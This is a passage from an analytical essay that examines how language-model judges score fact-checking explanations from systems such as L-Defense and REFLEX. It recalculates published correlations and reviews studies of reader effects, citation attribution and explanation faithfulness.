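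Human ratings give some support to the idea of a style penalty. On the 30 claims they rated, volunteers found the fluent explanations ChatGPT wrote from the claim alone more misleading than CofCED's copied sentences, while the judge rated CofCED's sentences as more misleading. To test the idea directly, a model could rewrite those sentences as a smooth paragraph with the same content, and the judge could score that paragraph. If the misleadingness score dropped a lot, the judge would have been scoring the prose.

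The "Oracle" explanations also scored higher than they would if the misleadingness score measured only agreement with the gold label. For these explanations, Bo Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT the gold label and had it explain why the label was right, so a pure measure of agreement would average close to 1. The averages were 1.52 on RAWFC and 1.85 on LIAR-RAW. On RAWFC, the judge must therefore have found something misleading in at least 13% of the explanations.

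### Scores for right and wrong verdicts

If the score follows the gold label, explanations for wrong verdicts should get much worse scores than explanations for right ones. A faithful explanation of a right verdict should get a 1. On RAWFC, an explanation that argues for a label next to the gold one might get a 3, and an explanation that argues for the opposite label might get a 5.

We can estimate how far apart the two groups are from the published figures for L-Defense with ChatGPT. It was right on about 61% of the RAWFC claims, or 122 of 200. Its average discrepancy of 1.30 gives a total of 260, or 104 steps of 2.5, so about 52 of its 78 wrong verdicts were one label off and 26 were at the opposite end. On the scale above, explanations of the wrong verdicts should average about 3.7. But if its explanations of right verdicts averaged 1.52, as the Oracle explanations did, the overall average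 of 1.91 means that those of wrong verdicts averaged only about 2.5. This estimate is rough, partly because the published accuracy is the best of ten runs, but it suggests that explanations of wrong verdicts typically score below the middle of the scale.

For REFLEX, Kong and colleagues published the split itself. REFLEX adjusts the model's internal activations along a direction learned from claims on which the original and the fine-tuned model disagree. Kong and colleagues call this direction an inference vector if it comes from claims where fine-tuning corrected the verdict, and a knowledge vector if it comes from claims where fine-tuning spoiled it. They report average misleadingness separately for the two:

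| Type of vector | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge vector | 1.52 | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| Inference vector | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.90 |

They interpret the lower overall misleadingness and the wider gap between right and wrong verdicts as signs that knowledge vectors are more closely tied to facts.

However, the two rows seem to come from different datasets. According to the paper's appendix, the best vector for the main versions of REFLEX was always an inference vector on RAWFC and a knowledge vector on LIAR-RAW and AVeriTeC, a third dataset that gives the evidence for each claim as questions and answers. Averaging the published scores of these versions, weighted by the number of claims, reproduces the 1.90 and the 1.58.

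That could explain the whole gap in the top row. AVeriTeC is much easier for these models, with a macro-F1 of 85 to 88, compared with 43 to 47 on LIAR-RAW. Its explanations also score much lower for misleadingness, at about 1.15 compared with 1.8. In the pooled data, most of the AVeriTeC explanations have right verdicts, and almost all the wrong verdicts come from LIAR-RAW. The paper doesn't give accuracy by dataset, but if the verdicts were right for 93% of the AVeriTeC claims and 55% of the LIAR-RAW claims, a judge that scored right and wrong verdicts the same within each dataset would still give averages of about 1.50 for right verdicts and 1.76 for wrong ones. That gap is slightly wider than the one Kong and colleagues found.

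The bottom row doesn't have this problem if all of it comes from RAWFC, and its gap is 0.02. More than a third of REFLEX's verdicts on that dataset were probably wrong, yet on average the judge rated the explanations for the wrong ones no more misleading than the rest.

This could happen in two obvious ways. Explanations of wrong verdicts may often fail to support those verdicts, as in the border example, so that the text is closer to the gold label than the verdict is. Or the judge may give most fluent explanations a 1 or a 2 without really comparing them with the label. Reading a few dozen explanations of wrong verdicts alongside their scores would probably show which is happening. The badly worded instruction about which end of the scale is good cannot be the whole cause, because if the judge sometimes reversed the scale, the averages for right and wrong verdicts would converge near 3,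 not near 1.9.

The results on LIAR-RAW are similarly puzzling. The version of REFLEX with the best published scores there averaged 1.77 for misleadingness, lower than the 1.85 for the Oracle explanations, which ChatGPT wrote after being given the gold label. REFLEX had only the claim, and with a macro-F1 of 43.61 it must have given many wrong verdicts. The comparison isn't exact, because Kong and colleagues used fewer claims and merged the labels. Still, it is hard to see how explanations from a system so often wrong could agree better with the gold label than explanations written to fit it.

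### The correlation with accuracy

Kong and colleagues also report that misleadingness correlates with accuracy at −0.96 and with macro-F1 at −0.85 across versions of their system. They take this as a sign that REFLEX's gains are closely related to more faithful explanations.

A strong correlation would be unsurprising even if the explanations had no effect on the scores. A judge that only compared the verdict with the gold label would give better scores to systems that are right more often, so the correlation would add no information beyond the accuracy figures.

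The way the data are pooled is a bigger problem. The same paper gives macro-F1 and misleadingness for 24 combinations of system version and dataset, so the correlation can be worked out again for each dataset:

| Claims from | Versions | Correlation of misleadingness with macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 24 | −0.87 |
| RAWFC | 9 | +0.46 |
| LIAR-RAW | 8 | +0.31 |
| AVeriTeC | 7 | −0.92 |

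The pooled figure differs slightly from the published −0.85, perhaps because Kong and colleagues included a different set of versions. On RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, the versions with better verdicts tend to have slightly more misleading explanations. The strong negative correlation appears when AVeriTeC, which has high accuracy and low misleadingness, is pooled with the other two. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

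Besides difficulty, AVeriTeC differs from the other datasets in that the model receives evidence with each claim and writes explanations of only about 24 tokens, compared with more than 260 for REFLEX on RAWFC. A one-sentence explanation that repeats the evidence has few opportunities for error. The low misleadingness scores could come from easier claims, the evidence or the brevity, and the pooled correlation can't separate these causes.

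The correlation within AVeriTeC is strong, but it mostly reflects the difference between two underlying models. All four versions built on Qwen-3 had better verdicts and lower misleadingness than all three built on LLaMA-2. With so few versions, the positive correlations on the other two datasets are too weak to show that accuracy makes explanations worse. The paper doesn't publish accuracy for each dataset, so readers can't check the −0.96 in the same way, but it presumably has the same problem. These correlations are not good evidence that less misleading explanations go with better verdicts when the claims stay the same.

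### What happens to readers

To find out whether an explanation misleads people, researchers have to measure what people believe after reading it. Bo Wang and colleagues began to do this with a test on 30 RAWFC claims. Ten volunteers judged whether the claims were true, half true or false, either from the claim alone or with L-Defense's explanations as well. They made fewer mistakes with the explanations, and Wang and colleagues conclude that L-Defense helps people understand the truth.

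The improvement may have little to do with the quality of the explanations. An explanation usually reveals the verdict, and L-Defense is right on about 60% of RAWFC claims, so a volunteer who copied its verdicts would do much better than someone guessing among three labels. A third condition, with the verdict but no explanation, would have shown how much the text added. The results are also averages over all the claims, so they can't show how often a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict led volunteers to misjudge a claim they would otherwise have judged correctly.

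A much larger experiment did look at wrong verdicts separately. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited a representative sample of 2,159 Americans and preregistered their main hypotheses. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines. Half were true and half false, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. One group answered whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, and some could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

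The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is from the same generation as the judge in the L-Defense and REFLEX studies and is long out of date. It correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did badly on the true headlines, calling 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that a participant believes minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised it by 18 percentage points. Compulsory fact-checks by ChatGPT lowered it by 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9, so they may have had no effect. ChatGPT was right about nearly all the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones.

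The breakdown by verdict is more useful for judging the misleadingness score, though it was exploratory and not part of the registered plan:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Effect on belief in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| True | False (4 headlines) | Fell by 12.8 points |
| True | Unsure (13 headlines) | No significant change |
| False | Unsure (2 headlines) | Rose by 9.1 points |
| False | False (18 headlines) | No significant change |

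An explanation can be "very misleading" by the definition without misleading most readers. When a true headline gets the verdict "false", the discrepancy is as large as possible, so a judge that followed its instructions would give a faithful explanation of that verdict a 5. Such fact-checks did harm, but they changed the answer of only about one participant in eight.

The results for "unsure" fact-checks are harder to reconcile with any score based on distance from the gold label. If "unsure" counts as the midpoint, like "half" on RAWFC, it is equally far from "true" and "false", so a judge would presumably give similar middling scores whether the headline was true or false. But "unsure" fact-checks made readers more likely to believe false headlines and had no clear effect on belief in true ones. This may be because people expect a fact-checker to say when a story is false, and treat anything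 less as mild support. The result may also depend on the particular stories, because this category had only two false headlines.

The experiment has other limits as a test of explanations. Participants saw ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons together, so the effects may come from the verdict alone. They also knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, while the human fact-checks named no source, so distrust of AI could explain part of the difference. Among participants who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who did were much more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. But people may be more inclined to look up headlines they already find believable.

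*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Its 406 participants, who included crowdworkers and journalists, judged news items with the help of a truthfulness rating from an AI system. Of these, 133 saw only the rating, 140 also saw highlighted passages and a readability level, and 133 saw the rating with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, partly from Snopes articles, to imitate the ideal output of a language model. The experiment therefore shows the effect of good explanations but not of the mistakes a model would make.

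Participants found the system more useful and easier to understand with either kind of explanation. Their median accuracy was higher with written explanations, but accuracy also varied more between participants. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident. Readers may therefore value an explanation that doesn't help them judge the news any better, so an automatic judge that predicted how useful readers find an explanation could still be poor at predicting whether it misleads them.

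None of these studies reports whether explanations with worse misleadingness scores cause readers to make more mistakes. Bo Wang and colleagues may have come close to testing this, since they collected ChatGPT's scores and readers' judgments for RAWFC samples of the same size, but they report only averages for each. A proper test would give different readers different explanations of the same claim and verdict, some scored 1 or 2 by the judge and others 4 or 5, and show another group the verdict without an explanation. If readers of the high-scoring explanations were wrong more often, the score would measure something about the text beyond what can be learned from the verdict.

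## Can the soundness score detect bad reasoning?

The judge's prompt defines soundness as whether an explanation "seems valid and logical". In the main text of the REFLEX paper, Kong and colleagues say the same score shows whether an explanation is "logically valid and grounded". This description drops "seems" and adds grounding, although their judge receives no evidence to check an explanation against. The appendix returns to the weaker wording, "appears valid and logical".

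The REFLEX paper also uses the soundness score twice, with misleadingness as a sign that REFLEX's explanations are more faithful, and with informativeness and readability as a sign that their style is more plausible. If a well-written but badly argued explanation can get a 5, the score supports only the conclusion about style.

### Valid, grounded or merely plausible

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. It is grounded if the evidence supports its statements, and plausible if readers find it convincing. (Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which is stricter than the judge's definition.)

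These properties can come apart, as three arguments about the Pelosi claim show. The first two are ChatGPT's, in brief, and the third is invented:

| Argument | Valid? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi called a nominee illegitimate, so she and the Court disagree, so the Court ruled against her | No | Probably, as far as Pelosi's remarks go |
| The sentences mention no such ruling, so there was none | Only if the sentences would have mentioned one | Yes, if they really don't mention one |
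| In December 2019 the Court barred the House from impeaching the president, so it ruled against the Speaker on impeachment | Yes | No, because there was no such decision |

A hurried reader might accept any of these arguments. The invented one may be the most convincing because it gives a date and a clear outcome. A judge without evidence could reject it only by remembering the events or by noticing that the gold label is "false".

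The second is an argument from silence, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was. A Supreme Court ruling on impeachment would have been front-page news, so finding no mention of one is good evidence that it didn't happen. But ChatGPT used the same argument to say that a true claim, about lions killing a suspected poacher, was false. The sentences it had received covered lion poaching, rhino poaching and the sale of a lion skeleton, but no such death. The silence is weak evidence here, because fewer outlets report a death in a South African game reserve, and L-Defense may have failed to pick out the right report. Bo Wang and colleagues attribute most of their system's errors on RAWFC to failures of that kind. The judge has access to neither the sentences nor the search, so it can't use them to assess how strong an argument from silence is.

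### Scores for the wrong side

Since L-Defense argues both sides of every claim, at least one of its arguments is always wrong. Bo Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT score both for the RAWFC test claims. The averages for soundness were:

| Gold label | Argument for "false" | Argument for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.92 | 4.45 |

For both true and false claims, the judge gave arguments for the correct side a higher average soundness score. But arguments for the wrong side still averaged about 3.9 out of 5.

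An argument for a wrong conclusion can be partly reasonable, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. For the claim about Apple slowing down iPhones, L-Defense's argument for "true" begins with a study by a Harvard PhD student that fits a long-standing suspicion among customers. This is weak but relevant evidence. The argument then treats falling iPhone shipments as a sign that Apple might be pushing people to upgrade, and relies on Harvard's reputation for rigour. A careful rater might give this argument a 3 and the Pelosi argument for "true" a 1. Without scores for individual arguments, or human ratings of the same texts, we can't say how much too high 3.9 is.

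The gap between the two sides is also weak evidence that the judge can detect good reasoning. If Bo Wang and colleagues used their usual prompt, it gave the judge the gold label, so the judge could have scored an argument lower just because it reached the wrong conclusion. The drop from 4.21 to 3.92 for "false" arguments fits this explanation, because these arguments often have the same form whether the claim is true or false. The drop could also reflect real differences in quality.

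An average gap can come from a minority of claims, too. For the 66 false claims, a gap of 0.33 adds up to about 22 points in total. If the judge never scored the wrong side higher, and the two scores never differed by more than a point, then the right side scored higher on about 22 claims and tied on the other 44. For the 67 true claims, the same calculation gives about 36 wins and 31 ties.

Bo Wang and colleagues use these scores to support an assumption behind L-Defense, that the side with the truth will produce the more informative and sounder argument. The scores can support this assumption only if the judge can recognise a sound argument. Using the same scores to prove that the judge can do so would be circular, because it would take the assumption about the arguments for granted.

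Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing ChatGPT without the label. Bo Wang and colleagues replaced the small classifier that chooses L-Defense's verdict with ChatGPT, which apparently had to decide from the same pairs of arguments, written here by LLaMA2. Averaged across the labels, ChatGPT chose the right verdict for 39% of claims, compared with 33% for guessing and 60% for the trained classifier. The arguments therefore contained clues to the right verdict that a much smaller model could learn to use, but ChatGPT mostly missed them. It may have struggled partly because it had to decide when to answer "half", which takes more than picking the better argument.

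### Top scores for wrong verdicts

Kong and colleagues reported average soundness scores separately for explanations of right and wrong verdicts. For the versions of REFLEX adjusted with inference vectors, which seem to be the RAWFC ones, both averages were 4.79. For the explanations of wrong verdicts to average that much, at least 78% of them must have scored 5, the top mark.

For versions adjusted with knowledge vectors, the average soundness scores were 4.74 for right verdicts and 4.67 for wrong ones. As with misleadingness, pooling LIAR-RAW with AVeriTeC could explain the difference. Under the same assumptions about accuracy, a judge that scored right and wrong verdicts alike within each dataset would produce averages of about 4.76 and 4.65, a larger gap than the published one.

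The judge's scores may be defensible. REFLEX writes these explanations from memory on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, so an explanation may reason correctly from a false claim, as in the invented argument about the Court. It could then deserve a high score for validity even though its verdict is wrong. Equal scores therefore fit the prompt's wording, but they are hard to reconcile with the description of soundness as a measure of grounding.

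The correlation between soundness and verdict quality has the same weakness as the one for misleadingness. Kong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between soundness and macro-F1 and conclude that REFLEX's gains are closely related to better logical coherence. Recalculating from their published scores gives 0.90 across all three datasets, but 0.35 within RAWFC, −0.29 within LIAR-RAW and 0.58 within AVeriTeC. With seven to nine versions per dataset, none of the within-dataset correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

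CofCED's copied sentences, which don't form a logical argument, score far below everything else on soundness. Among systems that write fluent paragraphs, the differences are small and sometimes odd. On RAWFC, REFLEX averaged 4.83 without access to the gold label, higher than the 4.73 for the Oracle explanations, which had access to it.

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

A judge's ability to find bad reasoning is easier to measure when researchers know where the flaw is. *C2-Faith* (2026) is a benchmark that applies this principle to PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step solutions to math problems. Some of its test items contain a step that no longer follows from the earlier ones. Others are missing steps, so the solution jumps to its conclusion.

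Deciding whether a solution contained an error was the easier part of the benchmark. When steps were missing, the judges consistently overestimated how complete the reasoning was. The main flaw in the argument for "true" on the Pelosi claim is also a missing step, between a disagreement and a court ruling. A judge that fills in such gaps will rate the argument as sounder than it is.

Mathematics is a cleaner test than news because news explanations always leave some steps to the reader. Still, researchers could take fact-checking explanations that people agree are well argued, delete or reverse one essential step in each, and score both versions. If the altered explanations kept scores of 4 or 5, we would know the judge was missing the flaws. Neither Bo Wang and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report doing this.

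### Does the evidence support the explanation?

Checking whether an explanation is grounded in the evidence requires access to that evidence, and it is easier if the explanation identifies which evidence it uses. L-Defense's explanations don't identify it, and the prompt allowed the language model to leave this out and to go beyond the supplied sentences. As a result, a reader can't easily tell what came from the news reports and what ChatGPT added.

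*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) required numbered citations and then tested them by hiding the numbers. It used 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset that pairs each claim with numbered evidence passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Passage 9 states that Facebook does not make donations based on shares, and passage 10 describes such posts as a long-running scam.

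The test has four steps:

1. A language model receives the claim, its gold label and a selection of passages, and writes an explanation with citations such as [9].
2. The researchers choose one passage and remove its citation from the explanation.
3. An annotator reads that passage and selects every sentence in the explanation that should cite it. There may be none, one or several.
4. The researchers compare these sentences with the ones that originally cited the passage.

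Suppose only one sentence originally cited passage 9, and the annotator selects that sentence and one other. Half the selected sentences are correct, so precision is 0.5. The annotator found the only sentence that cited the passage, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A high F1 means that readers can match the passages with the sentences that cite them.

Five people annotated one hidden citation for each claim. Xing and colleagues then had language models do the same task, first on one passage per claim and then on every passage in turn. These are the average F1 scores from the human annotators and from GPT-4:

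| Writer | Who chose the evidence | People, one passage | GPT-4, one passage | GPT-4, every passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA2 | People | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA2 | LLaMA2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Even the best explanations were far from perfect. LLaMA2 sometimes copied citations such as [1][2][3] straight from its instructions.

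Of the automatic annotators, GPT-4 agreed most closely with the human ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. Two older models that check whether one text implies another scored only 0.34 and 0.29. Xing and colleagues suggest that these models scored lower because they process each sentence in isolation, when its meaning may depend on the rest of the explanation. The figure of 0.65 somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers pooled the selections of all five annotators and treated all the wrong sentences as the same answer.

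GPT-4 and the human annotators also disagreed about the citations in explanations written by GPT-4. People found them more accurate when GPT-4 had chosen the evidence, while GPT-4 as annotator found the opposite. Xing and colleagues conclude that human-chosen evidence is better, and that checking every passage reveals this. But GPT-4 already rated the citations in these explanations more accurate with human-chosen evidence when it checked one passage per claim, so the change of annotator mattered more here than the number of passages.

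They also counted the explanations in which every citation passed, using an F1 of 0.6 as the threshold. With GPT-4 as writer and annotator, 31% passed when people had chosen the evidence and 9% when GPT-4 had. Some of this difference arises because people chose about three passages per claim and GPT-4 about five, which gave explanations based on GPT-4's choices more chances to fail. If every passage were equally likely to pass, independently of the others, the extra passages alone would cut 31% to about 15%. The choice of annotator also matters here. With GPT-3.5 as annotator, the two figures were 66% and 35%.

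Citation recovery covers something that soundness leaves out, but it has limits too. Xing and colleagues point out that it does not test whether an explanation is factually correct. It doesn't test validity either, since a writer could cite all of Pelosi's remarks accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A low score may also mean only that two passages make the same point. And the method can't be used on REFLEX's explanations for RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, because REFLEX writes them without evidence.

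### Giving the judge the evidence

A more direct approach is to give a judge the evidence and ask whether the explanation sticks to it. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared four ways of scoring faithfulness to the evidence. The small language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote explanations for 350 numerical claims from PolitiFact, and each method then scored them against the evidence:

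- G-Eval had the same Llama model rate the explanation from 1 to 5, with instructions to penalise any fact missing from the evidence.
- FactCC used a classifier to label each sentence as faithful or unfaithful.
- QAGs turned each sentence into a question, extracted an answer from the evidence, and measured how similar the answer was to the sentence.
- UniEval used a model trained to evaluate text by answering yes-or-no questions.

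Marinov then added sentences to the end of the explanations. Some were true but had nothing to do with the claim. Others were on topic but had no support in the evidence, which makes them more likely to fool a reader. The averages below are on a scale up to 1, and the match between averages and methods is inferred from the starting scores:

| Method | Original explanation | Three unrelated sentences added | Three unsupported sentences added |
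|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

FactCC and UniEval scores responded to off-topic material, but their averages rose slightly when the added sentences were on topic and unsupported. Only G-Eval's score clearly fell when unsupported sentences were added, and three of them lowered it by less than half a point on a five-point scale. G-Eval was given the evidence and explicit instructions to look for additions. The soundness judge is given neither, so there is little reason to expect it to detect them.

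Marinov also scored the explanations written by PolitiFact's journalists. G-Eval gave lower scores to these more often than to Llama's explanations, which Marinov sees as a bias towards machine-written text. That may be right, especially when the same model is both writer and judge. But journalists can use facts missing from the dataset's evidence, and a judge that followed its instructions should penalise explanations that do.

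The four methods barely agreed. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, so they evidently measured different things as "faithfulness". Their averages also weren't higher for explanations with correct labels. G-Eval, for example, averaged 4.75 for those and 4.88 for explanations with incorrect labels. Some independence between faithfulness and correctness is expected, since an explanation can follow poor evidence faithfully to a wrong label. The near-perfect averages are more worrying, because they leave little room to distinguish between explanations. Marinov acknowledges that a larger judge than Llama 3.1 8B might do better.

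### Did these reasons produce the verdict?

An explanation can match the evidence without being the reason for the verdict. Marinov also ran tests on HoVer, a dataset of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In some cases, adding one word to a claim led Llama to choose the wrong label, but its explanation stayed the same. The explanation therefore can't have included everything that determined the label.

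Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this kind of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that people's ratings of an explanation can't establish its faithfulness, because the raters don't know what happened inside the model. The same objection applies to a language model judge that reads only the explanation, because however well it assesses the logic, it can't tell whether the stated reasons played any part in the prediction.

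To find out, researchers have to change something and see how the system responds. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In the first, they insert words into the input until the prediction changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions them. An explanation would fail this test if, for example, adding "reportedly" to the Pelosi claim changed the verdict from "true" to "false", but the explanation discussed only Pelosi's quarrel with Barrett. In the second, they build a new input from only the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model makes the same prediction. Failing either test is evidence against an explanation, but passing both doesn't prove that it is faithful, because other influences may have gone untested.

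There is evidence of such hidden influences in step-by-step reasoning. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which Turpin and colleagues found that irrelevant features of the input systematically bias these explanations, and Lanham and colleagues found that models often take shortcuts to correct answers.

Recent papers sometimes use "faithfulness" for a property that a judge can check from the text. *C2-Faith*, for example, uses "faithful" for reasoning that supports its answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model scores a response 0, ½ or 1 depending on whether its reasoning contains the relevant information and is consistent with its final answer. To check the scores, the researchers compared judges on 16 outputs from a small mathematical model. The values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond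 chance, were 0.752 and 0.649. This suggests that the judges interpret the text similarly, but none of them observed how the model arrived at its answer.

Experiments that remove parts of L-Defense give a partial answer. Its arguments can influence the verdict because the classifier that produces it reads both of them. When Bo Wang and colleagues gave the classifier the extracted sentences instead of LLaMA2's arguments, macro-F1 on RAWFC fell from 60.12 to 51.83. When they kept the arguments but had LLaMA2 write them from randomly chosen sentences, it fell only to 56.35. The arguments seem to affect the verdict, but much of their usefulness may not depend on the particular evidence they discuss. These differences are uncertain because the test set has only 200 claims. For REFLEX on the same claims, Kong and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way for a single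 macro-F1 score.

REFLEX writes its verdict before its explanation, so nothing in the explanation can have influenced the verdict. The same internal processing may have shaped both, but readers can't tell from the text whether it did. Kong and colleagues say that they do not assume language models genuinely reason, and they define faithfulness only as consistency with instructions, context and logic. They trained REFLEX on explanations written by people, so when it describes how a rumour spread and what settled the matter, it is imitating a fact-checker's account of an investigation that the model never carried out.

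## What do the informativeness and readability scores reward?

An explanation that imitates a fact-checker's account usually contains dates, names and quotations. The informativeness score treats these details as "new information" and rewards them, whether or not they are true or relevant. The judge has no evidence to compare the explanation with, so "new" can only mean that the information isn't in the claim.

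### Background that readers don't need

Unlike informativeness, the 2020 criterion of coverage required an explanation to include every important point. For the Pelosi claim, Snopes's account makes three points: there was no such ruling, the rumour came from a blog post, and the post didn't support its headline. L-Defense's explanation for "false" includes only the first. Its remarks on Joe Biden, Obamacare and the president's financial records are new to someone who has read only the claim, but none of them affects whether the claim is true. The explanation could therefore get a good score for informativeness while covering only one of the three points.

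Coverage matters most for half-true claims, where a reader has to learn both what is right and what is wrong. REFLEX's explanation of President Obama's claim about the deficit gives two official forecasts, which count as new information, but leaves out the details that would make the claim only half true. But someone has to list the important points before coverage can be measured, so, like ROUGE, it depends on a fact-checker having already investigated the claim.

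The definition also has no defence against invention. Suppose someone adds this sentence to the explanation for "false": "The Court last considered an impeachment dispute in 2011, when it ruled by six votes to three that such matters belong to Congress." The sentence is fluent and fits the argument, but I made up the ruling for this example. The four scores ought to change as follows:

| Score | Under the prompt's definition | If the score reflected readers' interests |
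|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | No change, because the explanation still agrees with the gold label | Worse, because readers would believe in a ruling that never happened |
| Informativeness | Better, because the sentence adds background | No better, and arguably worse |
| Soundness | Probably better, because a precedent makes the conclusion seem more likely | Worse, because the argument now relies on a false premise |
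| Readability | No change | No change |

A judge that followed its instructions exactly would reward the invented ruling on one scale, probably two, and penalise it on none. It might still recognise from its training that the ruling is false, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to check.

Two explanations of the claim that Tom Hanks is related to Fred Rogers show how a judge handles invented details. Before Kong and colleagues adjusted it, their Qwen-3 model traced the connection through Hanks's father and added that Hanks had played a children's television host called "Mr. Hand" in two films. REFLEX traced it through his mother. ChatGPT called the film roles irrelevant and the first family tree inaccurate, but it described REFLEX's family tree, which contradicts itself, as "consistent with known facts". Since ChatGPT was comparing the two texts for misleadingness, we don't know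 how it would have scored either for informativeness.

### Informative arguments for the wrong side

When Bo Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT score L-Defense's arguments for both sides of the RAWFC claims, the averages for informativeness were:

| Gold label | Argument for "false" | Argument for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 | 3.95 |
| Half | 3.98 | 4.28 |
| True | 3.85 | 4.46 |

For false claims, arguments for the wrong side scored only 0.11 lower than arguments for the right side, or about seven points in total over 66 claims, compared with 0.61 lower for true claims. This difference may have more to do with the form of the arguments than with their accuracy. L-Defense often argues for "false" by pointing out that its sentences don't mention the event, which adds little background, while an argument for "true" needs some details. Over all 200 claims, arguments for "true" averaged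 4.23 and arguments for "false" averaged 3.96.

In practice, though, the judge doesn't reward every new fact. CofCED's copied sentences contain a lot of information that isn't in the claim, but they averaged only 2.89 for informativeness on RAWFC and 1.75 on LIAR-RAW, far below every other system. The judge may have penalised irrelevance, which the definition doesn't mention. It may also have marked these explanations down for being disjointed, since their readability scores were similarly low.

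### Does more background make explanations worse?

Kong and colleagues looked at how informativeness varied with other measures across versions of REFLEX. They report these correlations:

| Measure | Correlation with informativeness |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | −0.04 |
| Misleadingness | 0.26 |
| Soundness | 0.57 |
| Readability | −0.35 |

They say that additional background makes an explanation appear more logically grounded but often adds noise that makes the text less clear and "hurts decision quality".

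The figures don't support the last part. A correlation of −0.04 is practically zero, and background in an explanation can't affect a verdict that REFLEX has already written.

The trade-off with readability seems to come from pooling the datasets, as the correlations for misleadingness and soundness did. The published averages cover 24 versions, of which six are the models before any adjustment. Leaving those six out gives correlations close to the published ones, so Kong and colleagues probably did the same. These are the recalculated correlations between informativeness and readability:

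| Versions | All three datasets | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 adjusted versions | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| All 24 versions | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

When all 24 versions are included, the more informative versions are also more readable on every dataset. Without the unadjusted models, the correlations within datasets are unreliable, because each dataset has only five to seven versions and their scores hardly differ. On LIAR-RAW, for example, the readability scores all lie between 4.82 and 4.84. The pooled correlation of −0.37 arises mostly because RAWFC explanations are long and score slightly higher for informativeness, while AVeriTeC explanations are about a sentence long and score slightly higher for readability.

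Even a strong correlation between averages wouldn't show how adding background to an explanation affects its scores. A version of REFLEX could have high average informativeness and readability while its most informative explanations were its least readable. To test for a trade-off, researchers would need scores for individual explanations, or for pairs that differ only in the amount of background.

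### Long explanations

A judge may also give higher scores to longer texts. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published the average length of the explanations, in tokens. The table combines the lengths with the judge's average scores for informativeness (I) and readability (R):

| System | RAWFC tokens | I | R | LIAR-RAW tokens | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, claim only | 129 | 4.00 | 4.68 | 151 | 3.93 | 4.50 |
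| ChatGPT, claim and reports | 144 | 4.44 | 4.69 | 139 | 3.71 | 3.99 |
| Oracle | 202 | 4.46 | 4.72 | 221 | 4.44 | 4.69 |
| L-Defense with ChatGPT | 267 | 4.17 | 4.49 | 226 | 4.12 | 4.47 |
| L-Defense with LLaMA2 | 306 | 4.44 | 4.62 | 175 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CofCED | 298 | 2.89 | 2.46 | 221 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| REFLEX, unrefined | 788 | 4.78 | 4.55 | 118 | 4.48 | 4.65 |
| REFLEX, refined | 265 | 4.88 | 4.80 | 77 | 4.58 | 4.83 |

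Long explanations don't necessarily score well. CofCED's explanations are among the longest on RAWFC and have the worst scores, while REFLEX's refined explanations are the shortest on LIAR-RAW and have the best scores. L-Defense scores higher for informativeness with LLaMA2 than with ChatGPT on both datasets, even though the LLaMA2 explanations are longer on one dataset and shorter on the other.

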